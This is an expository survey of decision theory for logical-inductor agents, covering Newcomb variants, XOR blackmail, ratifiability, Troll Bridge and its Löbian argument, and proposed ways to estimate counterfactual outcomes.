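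Regret, a standard yardstick for learning algorithms, leads to the same choice. It is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best single action would have earned if everything else, including any predictions, had stayed the same. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, work out an example based on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more than that. The agent's average reward is

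$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac{p}{2} + \tfrac{p(1-p)}{4},$$

which rises from 1/4 when p is 0 to 3/4 when p is 1. But its regret is p²/4, which also rises with p. The only way to have no regret is to take both boxes every time, which earns the lowest reward available.

### Newcomb's problem with weaker and stronger predictors

Demski proved that LIEDT, the evidential agent, takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. Write $A_n = 1$ for taking one box and $A_n = 2$ for taking both. The utility is

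$$U_n = 10\,P_n(A_n=1) - \mathbf{1}[A_n=1],$$

where the last term is 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 otherwise. The opaque box is worth up to 10 units, in proportion to the probability that the inductor gives to one-boxing, and leaving the clear box behind costs 1 unit.

The inductor has access to its own prices, and exploration keeps the conditional estimates accurate. With p for the price of "$A_n = 1$", these estimates approach

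$$E_n(U_n \mid A_n=1) \to 10p - 1, \qquad E_n(U_n \mid A_n=2) \to 10p.$$

(Demski's published proof drops the factor of 10, but the difference is still 1.) Once the errors are small enough, LIEDT takes both boxes every day except when it explores. Its utility ends up close to zero, whereas an agent that reliably took one box would get close to 9. LICDT does the same, since p has the same value on exploration days as on any other.

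This is surprising for an agent that was supposed to be evidential. In the usual calculation, an evidential agent takes one box because doing so is a sign that the predictor expected it. But LIEDT's predictor, though it may be right on 99% of days, makes the same forecast on days when the agent takes both boxes and on days when it happens to take one. LIEDT already knows that forecast, so it learns nothing more about what is in the box from its own action.

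A defender of causal decision theory could accept this result, since the contents of the box really are settled by the time the agent chooses. But with a perfect predictor, LICDT fails to behave as causal decision theory prescribes. The opaque box is then full exactly when the agent takes one box, even on exploration days, so

$$U_n = 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[A_n=1] - \mathbf{1}[A_n=1] = 9\cdot\mathbf{1}[A_n=1].$$

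The utility depends only on the action, so the convergence theorem for such problems applies and both agents learn to take one box. LICDT has tried each action at random many times and found the box full whenever it took one box, so its data contain no evidence that the box was filled beforehand.

Suppose a predictor foresees the agent's exact action on a random fraction q of days and relies on the inductor's price on the rest. Taking one box then raises the expected contents of that box by 10q and gives up 1, so both agents take one box if q is above 10% and both boxes if it is below. Their choice depends on how often the predictor has information about the agent's action that the agent itself lacks. A predictor that is nearly always right only because the agent nearly always does the same thing gives the agent no reason to take one box.

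### An imitator in the prisoner's dilemma

The same reasoning costs the agent cooperation. In Garrabrant's example, LIEDT plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. With the earlier payoffs (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects), let the opponent cooperate with probability p, its estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate. The agent then expects 2p from cooperating and

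$$3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$$

from defecting.

Suppose both players start out cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent hasn't predicted it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects as well, and both end up with about 1. The agent sees the opponent cooperate less but never connects this with its own defections, because the opponent's move on any given day does not depend on what the agent does that day. If the agent cooperated with frequency p and the opponent matched it, the agent would average 1 + p, so it would do best by always cooperating.

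LIEDT and LICDT also defect against NicerBot, a somewhat more generous opponent discussed in *Predictable Exploration*. NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Two NicerBots end up cooperating with each other because each keeps raising its probability slightly above the other's. NicerBot rewards a player for being expected to cooperate, but LIEDT and LICDT learn only what they gain by cooperating on a particular day.

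### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent with more computing power than the predictor can work out what the prediction will be. Gary Drescher pointed out that this extra power seems to hurt the agent. Once the agent has calculated the prediction, it no longer treats the prediction as depending on its choice, so it takes both boxes. The weaker predictor can foresee this by general reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty. Researchers call this problem Agent Simulates Predictor.

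Vladimir Slepnev formalized the problem in 2011 for agents that search for proofs. *Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor* works through a similar version with two systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic and the stronger ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

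In the first case, the predictor searches through proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches through ZFC proofs up to some large length. The agent can prove that the predictor will predict one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It therefore takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

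Swapping the two systems gives the predictor ZFC with a length limit and the agent Peano arithmetic without one. The agent can trace every step of the predictor's search. If the opaque box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it can prove that taking both yields $1,000 and can prove nothing better. It takes both boxes in either case. All of this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

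A commenter on this version notes that the agent's axioms do not prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. So from the agent's point of view, the predictor might be unreliable, and taking both boxes could then be reasonable. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0 without also proving that it would yield $1,000,000.

Logical inductors remove this complication, since an inductor with enough time learns to trust what stronger axioms prove. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) sets up the problem so that the agent and the predictor differ only in computing time. The agent runs the inductor for n steps and the predictor runs it for g(n) steps, where g(n) is smaller than n. The predictor might fill the box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, or put in an amount proportional to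 its confidence. If the agent settles into always taking one box or always taking both, the predictor eventually gets it right every time.

Exploration fails here for the same reason as before. With the proportional rule and Demski's earlier payoffs, the utility is $10\,P_{g(n)}(A_n=1) - \mathbf{1}[A_n=1]$. The agent can compute $P_{g(n)}(A_n=1)$ exactly, and the predictor cannot foresee exploration. Whenever the agent explores by taking one box, that box holds the same amount as it would have if the agent had taken both, so the agent ends up 1 unit worse off. It therefore learns to take both boxes, and the predictor learns to leave the opaque one empty. Policy selection avoids this outcome by letting an earlier, less informed stage of the inductor decide how the agent will respond.

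Even someone who cares only about the first day's payoff can do better as an agent that takes one box. Suppose the predictor has the agent's source code, and both think for a while before the first day. The predictor can learn from closely similar problems without playing a single round, so it is likely to be right on the first day. The agent therefore doesn't need to build a reputation by taking one box for many days, and short-sightedness alone doesn't explain its failure to take one box.

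### XOR blackmail

Causal decision theory is supposed to do better than evidential decision theory when someone sends a letter like the one about the scandal. Demski's version, known as XOR blackmail, uses a disaster that happens 1% of the time and costs the agent 2 units. A researcher who can predict both the disaster and the agent asks for 1 unit. The letter arrives if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster happens, or the agent would pay. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) With $D_n$ for the disaster, and $A_n = 1$ for paying, the utility is

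$$U_n = -2\cdot\mathbf{1}[D_n] - \mathbf{1}[A_n=1].$$

An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a disaster, and it loses 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 on average. An agent that always pays gets the letter whenever there is no disaster. It pays 1 unit on 99% of days and still suffers the disaster on the other 1%, so it loses 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01.

Demski proved that LICDT learns to pay whenever it receives a letter and is not exploring. It compares paying with refusing using only the days when it received a letter and explored. When it explored by paying, there was never a disaster and its utility was −1. When it explored by refusing, there was always a disaster and its utility was −2, so it concludes that paying is better by 1.

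A randomised trial works because nothing about the patients depends on which treatment they will be assigned. Here the researcher knows in advance which way the agent will explore and uses this to decide whether to send the letter. As a result, among the days when a letter arrives, disasters happen on all the days the agent refuses and none of the days it pays. Refusing does not cause the disasters, but LICDT cannot tell this from its data.

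If the researcher predicts the agent no better than the agent predicts itself, the letter does not depend on whether the agent is about to explore. The chance of a disaster, given the letter, is then the same whether the agent pays or refuses, so paying costs the agent a unit for no benefit. Demski states that both LICDT and LIEDT refuse in this case and that both pay when the researcher is perfect, but he proves this only for LICDT with a perfect researcher.

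Setting up the problem is technically difficult because the agent has to know whether it received a letter, but the researcher has to know how the agent would respond to one before deciding whether to send it. Demski handles this with a simulated copy of the agent that always receives the letter. The researcher observes what the copy does and then decides whether to send a letter to the real agent.

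Demski later found that the agents can refuse to pay after all, though for a reason Demski called "absolutely terrible". This happens when the disaster is much rarer than exploration and the agent explores by the belief-based chicken rule, which forbids any action the agent is too sure it will take. Say ε is 1% and the disaster strikes once in a million days. Suppose the agent pays on at least 1% of all days. Letters that it pays then outnumber letters that announce a disaster by at least 10,000 to 1, so on receiving a letter, it becomes more than 99.9% sure that it will pay. The rule forbids paying when the agent is more than 99% sure it will pay, so it refuses. This contradicts the assumption, so the agent must pay on fewer than 1% of days.

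So on most days the researcher simulates the agent, finds that it would refuse, and sends nothing. The agent avoids nearly all the losses, but it refuses because it is almost certain that it will pay, without using its estimates of what paying and refusing would bring. Demski says other ways of triggering exploration do only a little better.

In transparent Newcomb, where both boxes are see-through, the same rule makes the agent lose the prize. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone on seeing that it is full. Suppose the agent saw a full box infinitely often. Each time, it would have taken only that box, since otherwise the box would have been empty. It would learn this pattern and become nearly certain, on seeing a full box, that it was about to take one box. But the rule makes it do something else whenever its confidence exceeds 1 − ε, so it can see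 a full box only finitely many times. After that, the box is always empty, because each day the predictor finds that the exploration rule would make the agent take both boxes if it saw a full one. This happens even if the agent greatly prefers to take one box.

### Ratifiability

LICDT and LIEDT were meant to disagree in the way that causal and evidential decision theory do, but they take both boxes together, take one box together and pay blackmail together. Demski's explanation uses an older idea from philosophy. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey introduced it in the second edition of the book *The Logic of Decision*. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that knows it has made that choice. In one formulation, an action a* is ratifiable if

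$$a^* \in \arg\max_a\; E_{P(\cdot\,\mid A=a^*)}\big[\,U \mid do(A=a)\,\big].$$

The agent first updates on the news that it will choose a*, and then asks what it would gain by doing something else.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns it will take one box becomes confident that the opaque box contains the million, and then prefers to take both. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. Taking both is ratifiable, because an agent that learns it will do so expects the opaque box to be empty and still prefers both. Jeffrey wanted evidential decision theory to agree with causal decision theory in such cases.

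Some problems have no ratifiable action. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If the second player faces a skilled predictor, learning that they are about to show heads makes them prefer tails, and vice versa. The player can only settle on a mixture that gives each face a 50% chance. An agent based on an inductor can reach this mixture without a source of randomness, much like the algorithm that goes left whenever it thinks going left is unlikely. The agent knows that it is balanced at the point where neither face looks better, but it can't tell which face it will show.

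Logical inductors automatically make choices ratifiable, because in the long run they learn how likely the agent is to take each action. An agent with this knowledge learns nothing from its own action about a predictor who has no further information. Philosophers call a similar argument the tickle defence of evidential decision theory. If whatever inclines an agent to act also gives it a noticeable feeling, the agent can take that feeling into account beforehand, and the action itself adds no evidence.

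Demski argues on these grounds that LIEDT and LICDT are genuine versions of evidential and causal decision theory. People who say that an evidential agent takes one box usually assume that its action is correlated with the prediction, without checking whether the correlation remains given everything the agent knows. The agent may know its own source code and what the predictor observed. The correlation then concerns only the result of a computation, and the agent needs a theory of logical uncertainty to estimate its strength. Philosophers have distinguished the two theories because a theory of rational choice should also cover agents that know themselves poorly. Demski doubts that this matters for advanced AI, since results on logical induction and related work suggest that such systems need not have deep gaps in their self-knowledge.

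The other half of the explanation concerns predictors that know more than the agent. Demski proposes a "law of logical causality". Under this law, if learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action. Learning a perfect predictor's forecast would tell the agent what it is about to do, so the forecast counts as an effect, and the agent takes one box. A forecast based on the agent's own inductor tells it nothing new, so that forecast doesn't count as an effect. In XOR blackmail, an agent that holds the letter and learns that there is no disaster can infer that it will pay. Under the law, the agent must therefore treat the disaster as an effect of its choice, which is the same mistake LICDT makes.

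Demski described the law as rough and did not prove it. It summarises how an agent that learns by exploring will behave, not how it should reason, since such an agent cannot discover that a better-informed predictor acted first. The law gives the right answer about a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem and the wrong answer about the disaster, both for the same reason.

Exploration and ratifiability are also connected in agents that don't use logical inductors. Bell and colleagues study value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the reward from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate, and the agent becomes ever less likely to take an action it rates lower, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In their Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p expects 10p from one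 box and 5 + 10p from both. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, but only always taking both is ratifiable. If the agent stops exploring, the theorem gives a weaker condition, which always taking one box meets. Such an agent might keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would earn more.

These agents don't always settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1976, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and it dies if Death has predicted its choice. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action, except for a shrinking amount of exploration, can't mix the two evenly, so it never settles. Bell and colleagues also simulated agents whose probability of taking an action rises smoothly with its rating. In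 a version where being caught in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, these agents reliably learned the best policy, fleeing two-thirds of the time, as long as their randomness faded slowly. But in a rock-paper-scissors game where a loss gives −10 and a win gives 1, their simulated agents kept cycling between the three moves.

Oesterheld and colleagues define a different kind of learner, which never estimates the reward an untaken action would have brought. It considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more than the agent expects to get, and may reject it only if the rewards fall far enough short of the promises. The agent must also not overestimate its own rewards on average. When taking one box always brings the million, a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises the million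 is right every time, so the agent must earn at least that much on average. The proof requires one-boxing to bring the million every time, so it covers the perfect predictor, against whom LIEDT does well anyway. The result for the prisoner's dilemma is more of an improvement. Two of these agents can settle on cooperation even though each cares only about the current round, while learners that minimise regret always end up defecting. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

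### Fair problems and a conjecture

No one could expect LIEDT and LICDT to agree in every problem. An environment could, for instance, pay an agent well for exploring into an action and badly for choosing the same action deliberately. Demski therefore compares them on what he calls fair problems. Let $\pi(a)$ be the limit of $P_n(A_n=a)$, the long-run probability of action a. A problem is fair if there is a function u such that, for every agent whose action probabilities have limits,

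$$\lim_{n\to\infty} E_n(U_n \mid A_n=a) \;=\; \lim_{n\to\infty} E_n(U_n \mid A_n=a \wedge S_n) \;=\; u(a,\pi).$$

The first equality requires an action to have the same payoff whether or not it comes from exploration. The second requires the payoff to depend on the agent's long-run behavior, not on the theory that produces it. Demski was not especially happy with this definition, partly because it uses the agent's own inductor to measure the probabilities.

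A fair problem is continuous if small changes in $\pi$ make only small changes in u. Every such problem has at least one equilibrium, a value of $\pi$ at which the agent, except when exploring, takes only actions that are best given $\pi$. Newcomb's problem with the agent's own inductor has $u(1,\pi) = 10\pi(1) - 1$ and $u(2,\pi) = 10\pi(1)$, so its only equilibrium is to take both boxes. LIEDT and LICDT have the same equilibria, and if either converges in a continuous fair problem, it converges to one of them.

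The agents can still differ, because either might fail to converge or they might reach different equilibria. Bell and colleagues describe a game with several equilibria, in which an agent plays against someone who draws moves from the agent's own policy. Both players get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The equilibria are always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. An agent that has settled on b earns nothing when it explores a, although switching to a for good would double its payoff.

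Demski conjectured that LICDT and LIEDT can reach the same set of outcomes in a narrower class of problems, where the payoff on day n depends only on the agent's action and, continuously, on the probabilities in $P_n$. According to the conjecture, if some logical inductor leads LICDT to a given equilibrium, then some logical inductor, perhaps a different one, leads LIEDT there too. Demski could not prove this, but he did prove the earlier convergence theorem, which covers payoffs that depend on the action alone.

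Demski had more success with causal diagrams, which leave out logical uncertainty. He proved that causal and evidential decision theory allow the same choices under three assumptions: the agent gives every action at least a small probability, it knows the probabilities it has settled on, and nothing apart from those probabilities affects which action it takes. Once the agent knows the probabilities, its action carries no evidence about anything that came before, so the causal and evidential estimates are equal. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, 2018), he calls the third assumption the hardest to accept. It requires the agent's randomisation to be under its control, so that nothing in the environment has already determined the outcome.

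## Troll Bridge, a problem that punishes exploration

Demski's definition of a fair problem leaves out environments that reward an action differently depending on whether the agent explored or chose it deliberately. Troll Bridge is an environment of this kind. An agent can stay where it is or cross a bridge to somewhere better, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. With $A_n = 1$ for crossing and $A_n = 0$ for staying, the utility is

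$$U_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } A_n = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } A_n = 1 \text{ and } S_n \text{ is true},\\ 10 & \text{if } A_n = 1 \text{ and } S_n \text{ is false}.\end{cases}$$

The troll must have enough computing power to work out the price of $S_n$, since no efficient predictor can foresee exploration.

The ideas are mainly Sam Eisenstat's, and Demski published a sketch of them in 2017. If ε is 1%, an agent that crosses whenever it is not exploring averages 9.925. According to the sketch, an agent based on a logical inductor will eventually refuse to cross, even if it has been crossing safely for years.

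### The learning trap

Suppose LIEDT starts out believing that crossing is a bad idea. It then crosses only when it explores, about one day in 200, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. Its estimate for crossing approaches 0 and its estimate for staying approaches 5, so its experience confirms its initial belief. LICDT ends up the same way whatever it believes at first, because it judges crossing only by the days when it explored.

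An optimistic LIEDT does much better. If it crosses deliberately on 99% of days and by exploring on another 0.5%, its average utility on the days it crosses is 10 × 0.99/0.995, or about 9.95, so its experience gives it no reason to stop crossing.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) does not count this trap as the real problem, because an agent can escape it by starting with the right beliefs. The troll could make failure certain by also punishing anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, but then no agent could build up a record, and refusing to cross would be sensible. In the real Troll Bridge, the agent could cross safely, but its own reasoning stops it whatever it believed at the start.

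### The Löbian argument

Like the spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem, the argument relies on Löb's theorem. Let $Z_n$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, its utility is 0", and let $\Box_n Z_n$ mean that the deductive process has supplied a proof of $Z_n$ by day n. Demski wrote the sketch for an agent that picks its policy at an earlier stage of the inductor. For an agent with a single stage and a large enough n, it goes as follows.

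1. Suppose $\Box_n Z_n$.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on day n.
3. The agent's program lets it cross for only two reasons: it is exploring, or its estimate for crossing is at least as high as its estimate for staying.
4. The inductor has a proof that crossing yields 0, and it can easily prove that staying yields 5. By now its prices respect such proofs, so the estimates are close to 0 and 5, and the agent cannot be crossing because of them.
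5. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is 0.
6. So, given $\Box_n Z_n$, crossing does yield 0. In symbols, $\Box_n Z_n \to Z_n$.
7. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove all of this. By Löb's theorem, they also prove $Z_n$.
8. Once the inductor has found the proof, its estimate for crossing drops to about 0, and the agent stays put except when it explores.

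These steps don't use the agent's record of safe crossings. Once the agent accepts the proof, it crosses only when exploring, which makes $Z_n$ true. Its average utility falls from 9.925 to 4.975.

Exploration also keeps the price of "$A_n = 1$" from shrinking towards zero, so a proof about crossing eventually determines the estimate for crossing. This helps the agent when the theorem describes what would happen if the agent chose deliberately, but here it makes the estimate agree with a theorem that is true only because the agent believes it.

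Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. The step from having a proof to having accurate estimates is delicate, because an inductor's prices are only approximately consistent and nobody can say in advance how large n must be. Demski suggested that the inductor could check its own prices to determine when n is large enough. Another difficulty is that Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length, while $\Box_n$ covers only proofs found by day n. Versions of the theorem for limited proof searches exist, but they need extra assumptions. A fuller post, *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019), works through the argument for simpler agents and states the result for logical inductors, but omits the proof for them.

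### The version with proofs alone

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, involves no exploration. The agent gets 5 if it stays. If it crosses, it gets 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise it stays. Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent crosses, it gets 0, even though one would expect it to get 10, since hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

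To see why, suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the assumption that the agent crosses and gets something other than 0. The payoff then implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent's program implies that it crossed because there is a proof that crossing pays 10. Peano arithmetic can verify this proof, so it also proves that the agent crosses. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot also prove that crossing pays 0, so it does not refute the added assumption. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So the assumption contradicts Peano arithmetic, which means that the agent gets 0 if it crosses.

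The example refuted a conjecture of Garrabrant's about how to tell what would follow if a false statement were true. Under the conjecture, if the axioms prove that φ implies ψ and do not prove that φ implies not-ψ, then ψ would hold if φ did. For the bridge, the conjecture implies that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent crossed. Comparing proof lengths does not help, because Eisenstat's example also works when the proof that crossing yields 0 is short and any proof that it yields 10 is very long. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

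Eisenstat calls the reasoning "causally backwards". The proof search causes the agent's action, but the reasoning goes from the action to what the search must have found. This is valid logic, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent crossed. Causal decision theory cuts the link from an action back to its causes, and Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logical reasoning.

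### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski grants that an agent that acts only on proofs has some excuse for staying, since it cannot prove its own axioms consistent, but an agent with probabilities should be able to treat the explosion as a small risk. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that normally maximises expected utility but crosses at once if it assigns probability zero to crossing (the "chicken rule"). The troll blows up the bridge only if the chicken rule made the agent cross. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying 0 and an explosion −10.

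The same argument applies. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields −10, it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and crossing would then yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing yields −10, so it stays. It would stay even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain of the explosion and never weighs the risk against the prize.

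Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In this problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though refusing doesn't remove it. The agent at the bridge likewise refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that something is wrong with its reasoning.

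A commenter on the post thinks refusing to cross may be reasonable, since an agent that crossed would have proved that crossing was a good idea and therefore that it was itself consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can prove. Demski agrees that it isn't obvious who is right, but compares the problem to chess. A player considering a move should not assume that only a terrible player would make it and that all the later moves will therefore be terrible. That assumption would make the move look bad only because the player had already ruled it out.

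The comparison is more convincing for the agent with probabilities, which has no independent reason to expect an explosion. But dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it is meant to prevent, and Demski considers those much more common than trolls.

### A wealthy trader who wants to cross

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did not believe the argument about logical inductors. In a comment on the 2017 sketch, he asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth used its bets to get the agent to cross the bridge.

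Such a trader could keep buying contracts that pay out if the agent crosses and does well. Unlike the wealthy trader's bets on the 10, these contracts would pay out nearly every day. If the trader could keep the estimate high even after a proof of $Z_n$ appeared, the agent would cross deliberately and get 10. It would then be false that $Z_n$ is true whenever it is provable, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

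Demski replied that this depends on how closely the inductor's beliefs follow proofs. In one version, a sentence's price jumps to a dollar as soon as a proof appears, so a proof of $Z_n$ would ruin the trader immediately. In the standard version, the price rises to a dollar quickly but not immediately. Demski expected the same outcome there but could see how the difference might block the argument, and wanted someone to check it.

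*Passing Troll Bridge* takes up the question, with payoffs of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. It concludes that the agent probably fails if prices jump. The standard inductor also seems able to fail, because of a loophole in how it limits traders' budgets. It scales down trades that could lose too much money, but buying a proved sentence can't lose money in any plausible world, so such purchases are unlimited. Even a poor trader can wait for a proof of $Z_n$ and then buy so many shares that the wealthy trader no longer matters. A proof of $Z_n$ would therefore stop the agent from crossing, as the Löbian argument requires.

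The loophole also matters for the 5-and-10 problem. Once a proof about the 10 appeared, other traders could overwhelm a wealthy trader who was holding the agent to the 5. *Passing Troll Bridge* therefore rejects the argument that different logical inductors can lead to different choices there. This fits Eisenstat's earlier point that a short proof would fix the estimate. However, the paper conjectures that the order in which proofs arrive could still lead any inductor to either bill.

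The post's remedy limits how many shares a trader can move at once, based on the least wealth the trader might have. A rich enough trader can then keep the agent crossing. It buys contracts on a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and spends all it has if necessary to keep them above 50.5 cents. The estimate for staying is by then within half a cent of 50, so crossing looks better. Opposing traders sell these contracts for at most 51 cents, but the contracts pay a dollar on nearly every crossing, so those traders should run out of money long before they can outbid the wealthy trader. Since a proof of $Z_n$ would no longer stop the agent, the Löbian argument fails and the proof never appears.

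This modified market is not a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on sentences that already have proofs. The post argues that all the theorems in the 2016 paper still hold, since the traders used to prove them do not need such large bets.

The claim that the agent keeps crossing also has gaps. The post assumes that exploration is truly random and that news of explosions does not reach the market faster than news of safe crossings. It also relies on an unproved conjecture that a gambler with worse odds and much less money will very probably never catch up with a richer opponent. The author was "extremely confident" of this conjecture but called the whole solution "horribly hacky".

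In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that escaping the problem by loosening the tie between belief and proof seems unprincipled. Tightening the tie improves the agent's beliefs, since it stops traders from collecting free money, but in Troll Bridge it makes the agent's decisions much worse. No principle of good reasoning explains why an agent should tolerate looser beliefs in this one case.

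### Counterfactual estimates that are not conditional probabilities

Demski prefers an agent that believes everything it has proved and crosses anyway. An agent can do this if it does not choose by conditional probabilities. Demski adds a separate counterfactual, C(A|B), to the inductor's language to mean that A would be true if B were. Its one basic rule is that if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true. The agent can test a counterfactual by taking the action it concerns, but a proof of "if B then A" does not establish C(A|B).

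Suppose the agent's counterfactual estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If it had a proof that crossing yields −10, its conditional estimate would fall, but its counterfactual estimate could stay at 10. It would then cross deliberately and get 10, so the proof cannot exist as long as the axioms prove only truths. Without the proof, the conditional estimate can stay at 10 as well, and the two estimates would differ only if the proof existed.

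Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional estimates to agree in real situations because of another argument, that a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from any agent whose estimates differ. The basic rule is too weak to ensure agreement. In Demski's example, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The clear box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if it is full. The agent starts out sure that taking both boxes always brings $1 more than taking only the opaque one. When it takes only the opaque box and gets $10, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both.

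Some trader may know that taking both boxes would have earned the agent only $1. With an ordinary conditional bet, the trader would get its money back because the agent took one box. A bet on the counterfactual stays open, and no observation will ever settle it, so the trader probably loses its money to traders who hold the majority view. Demski could not find a way for such a trader to profit, but left open whether one exists.

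One possible repair is to add rules that make counterfactual estimates approach conditional ones as evidence comes in, without forcing them to always be equal. Another is a new kind of conditional bet. Like the current kind, it would be refunded if the condition turned out false, but traders could not build it from ordinary shares, so a proof of "if B then A" would not automatically fix its price. This would mean giving up the definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even where the denominator is well above zero. The agent would most likely still need the chicken rule, but Demski thinks it could pass Troll Bridge, because an agent that crossed despite a proof that crossing was bad might have had a good reason.

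A troll might instead punish agents whose counterfactual and conditional estimates differ. Demski answers that staying off the bridge would then be correct, because this troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and those who do follow it don't cross either. A more serious danger is that the rules for counterfactuals might come to resemble ordinary logic. The troll could then blow up the bridge if those rules were inconsistent, and the Löbian argument would work again.

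Demski thought these ideas had a good chance of settling how agents should estimate the results of actions they don't take, but had not built an agent that used either repair. Neither repair would make an agent pay in counterfactual mugging.

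## Other ways to learn what untaken actions would do

Demski's repairs for Troll Bridge keep one market and change what traders can bet on. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, gives every action a market of its own. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible action a as an input and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. These bets produce a set of prices $\hat P_n[a]$, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

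$$\hat E_n[a](U_n) = \sum_{\sigma} \hat P_n[a](\sigma)\,U_n(\sigma),$$

where σ runs over strings of n bits, each describing one way things could turn out, and $U_n(\sigma)$ is the utility if they do.

This formula doesn't use the price of "$A_n = a$", so the estimate can't go wrong through dividing one tiny price by another. A trader's budget depends only on how well it did on earlier bets about actions the agent went on to take. For those actions, the prices form a logical inductor.

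Traders never lose money on bets about the actions the agent doesn't take, so the wealthy trader from the 5-and-10 problem can still keep the agent taking the 5. Benson-Tilsen thought the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offered it as a baseline for better schemes.

### Early exploration with later knowledge

Exploration ends the wealthy trader's control, but a weak predictor cannot foresee it, so exploring agents take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. In Nisan Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, the agent decides at an early stage m of the inductor whether to explore, and it takes its estimates from the prices at that stage. A predictor that has computed past stage m can predict the exploration. The agent then learns that the opaque box is full when it takes one box and empty when it takes both, so it takes one.

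The difficulty is that $P_m$ has so little information. Suppose the full opaque box is worth 10. The clear box is usually worth 1, but it is worth 20 on days when a long calculation comes out a certain way. The agent should take both boxes on those days only. If it does, $P_m$ learns to treat "the agent takes both boxes" as evidence that the clear box is worth 20. Its estimate for taking both rises to about 20, against 10 for taking only the opaque box. The agent therefore takes both boxes on ordinary days too, and gets 1.

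Stiennon's remedy combines the early stage's ignorance of the action with the later stage's knowledge of the bonus. Let X be the result of the long calculation. The counterfactual estimate for action a is

$$\sum_{x} P_n(X = x)\; E_m(U_n \mid A_n = a,\, X = x).$$

On an ordinary day, the late prices $P_n$ put nearly all their weight on "no bonus", and the agent compares 10 with 1. On a bonus day it compares 10 with 20.

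This requires the early stage to regard X as independent of the action. If X revealed the action, conditioning on X and a different action would again mean conditioning on something almost impossible. Where X is not independent, Stiennon replaces it with a scrambled version, Y, that gives the early stage as much information as possible about X but none about the action. Differential privacy, a field of computer science, deals with similar problems, such as publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member's data. Stiennon sketched a proof that, for a suitable inductor, the agent does almost as well as the best agent that always takes the same action.

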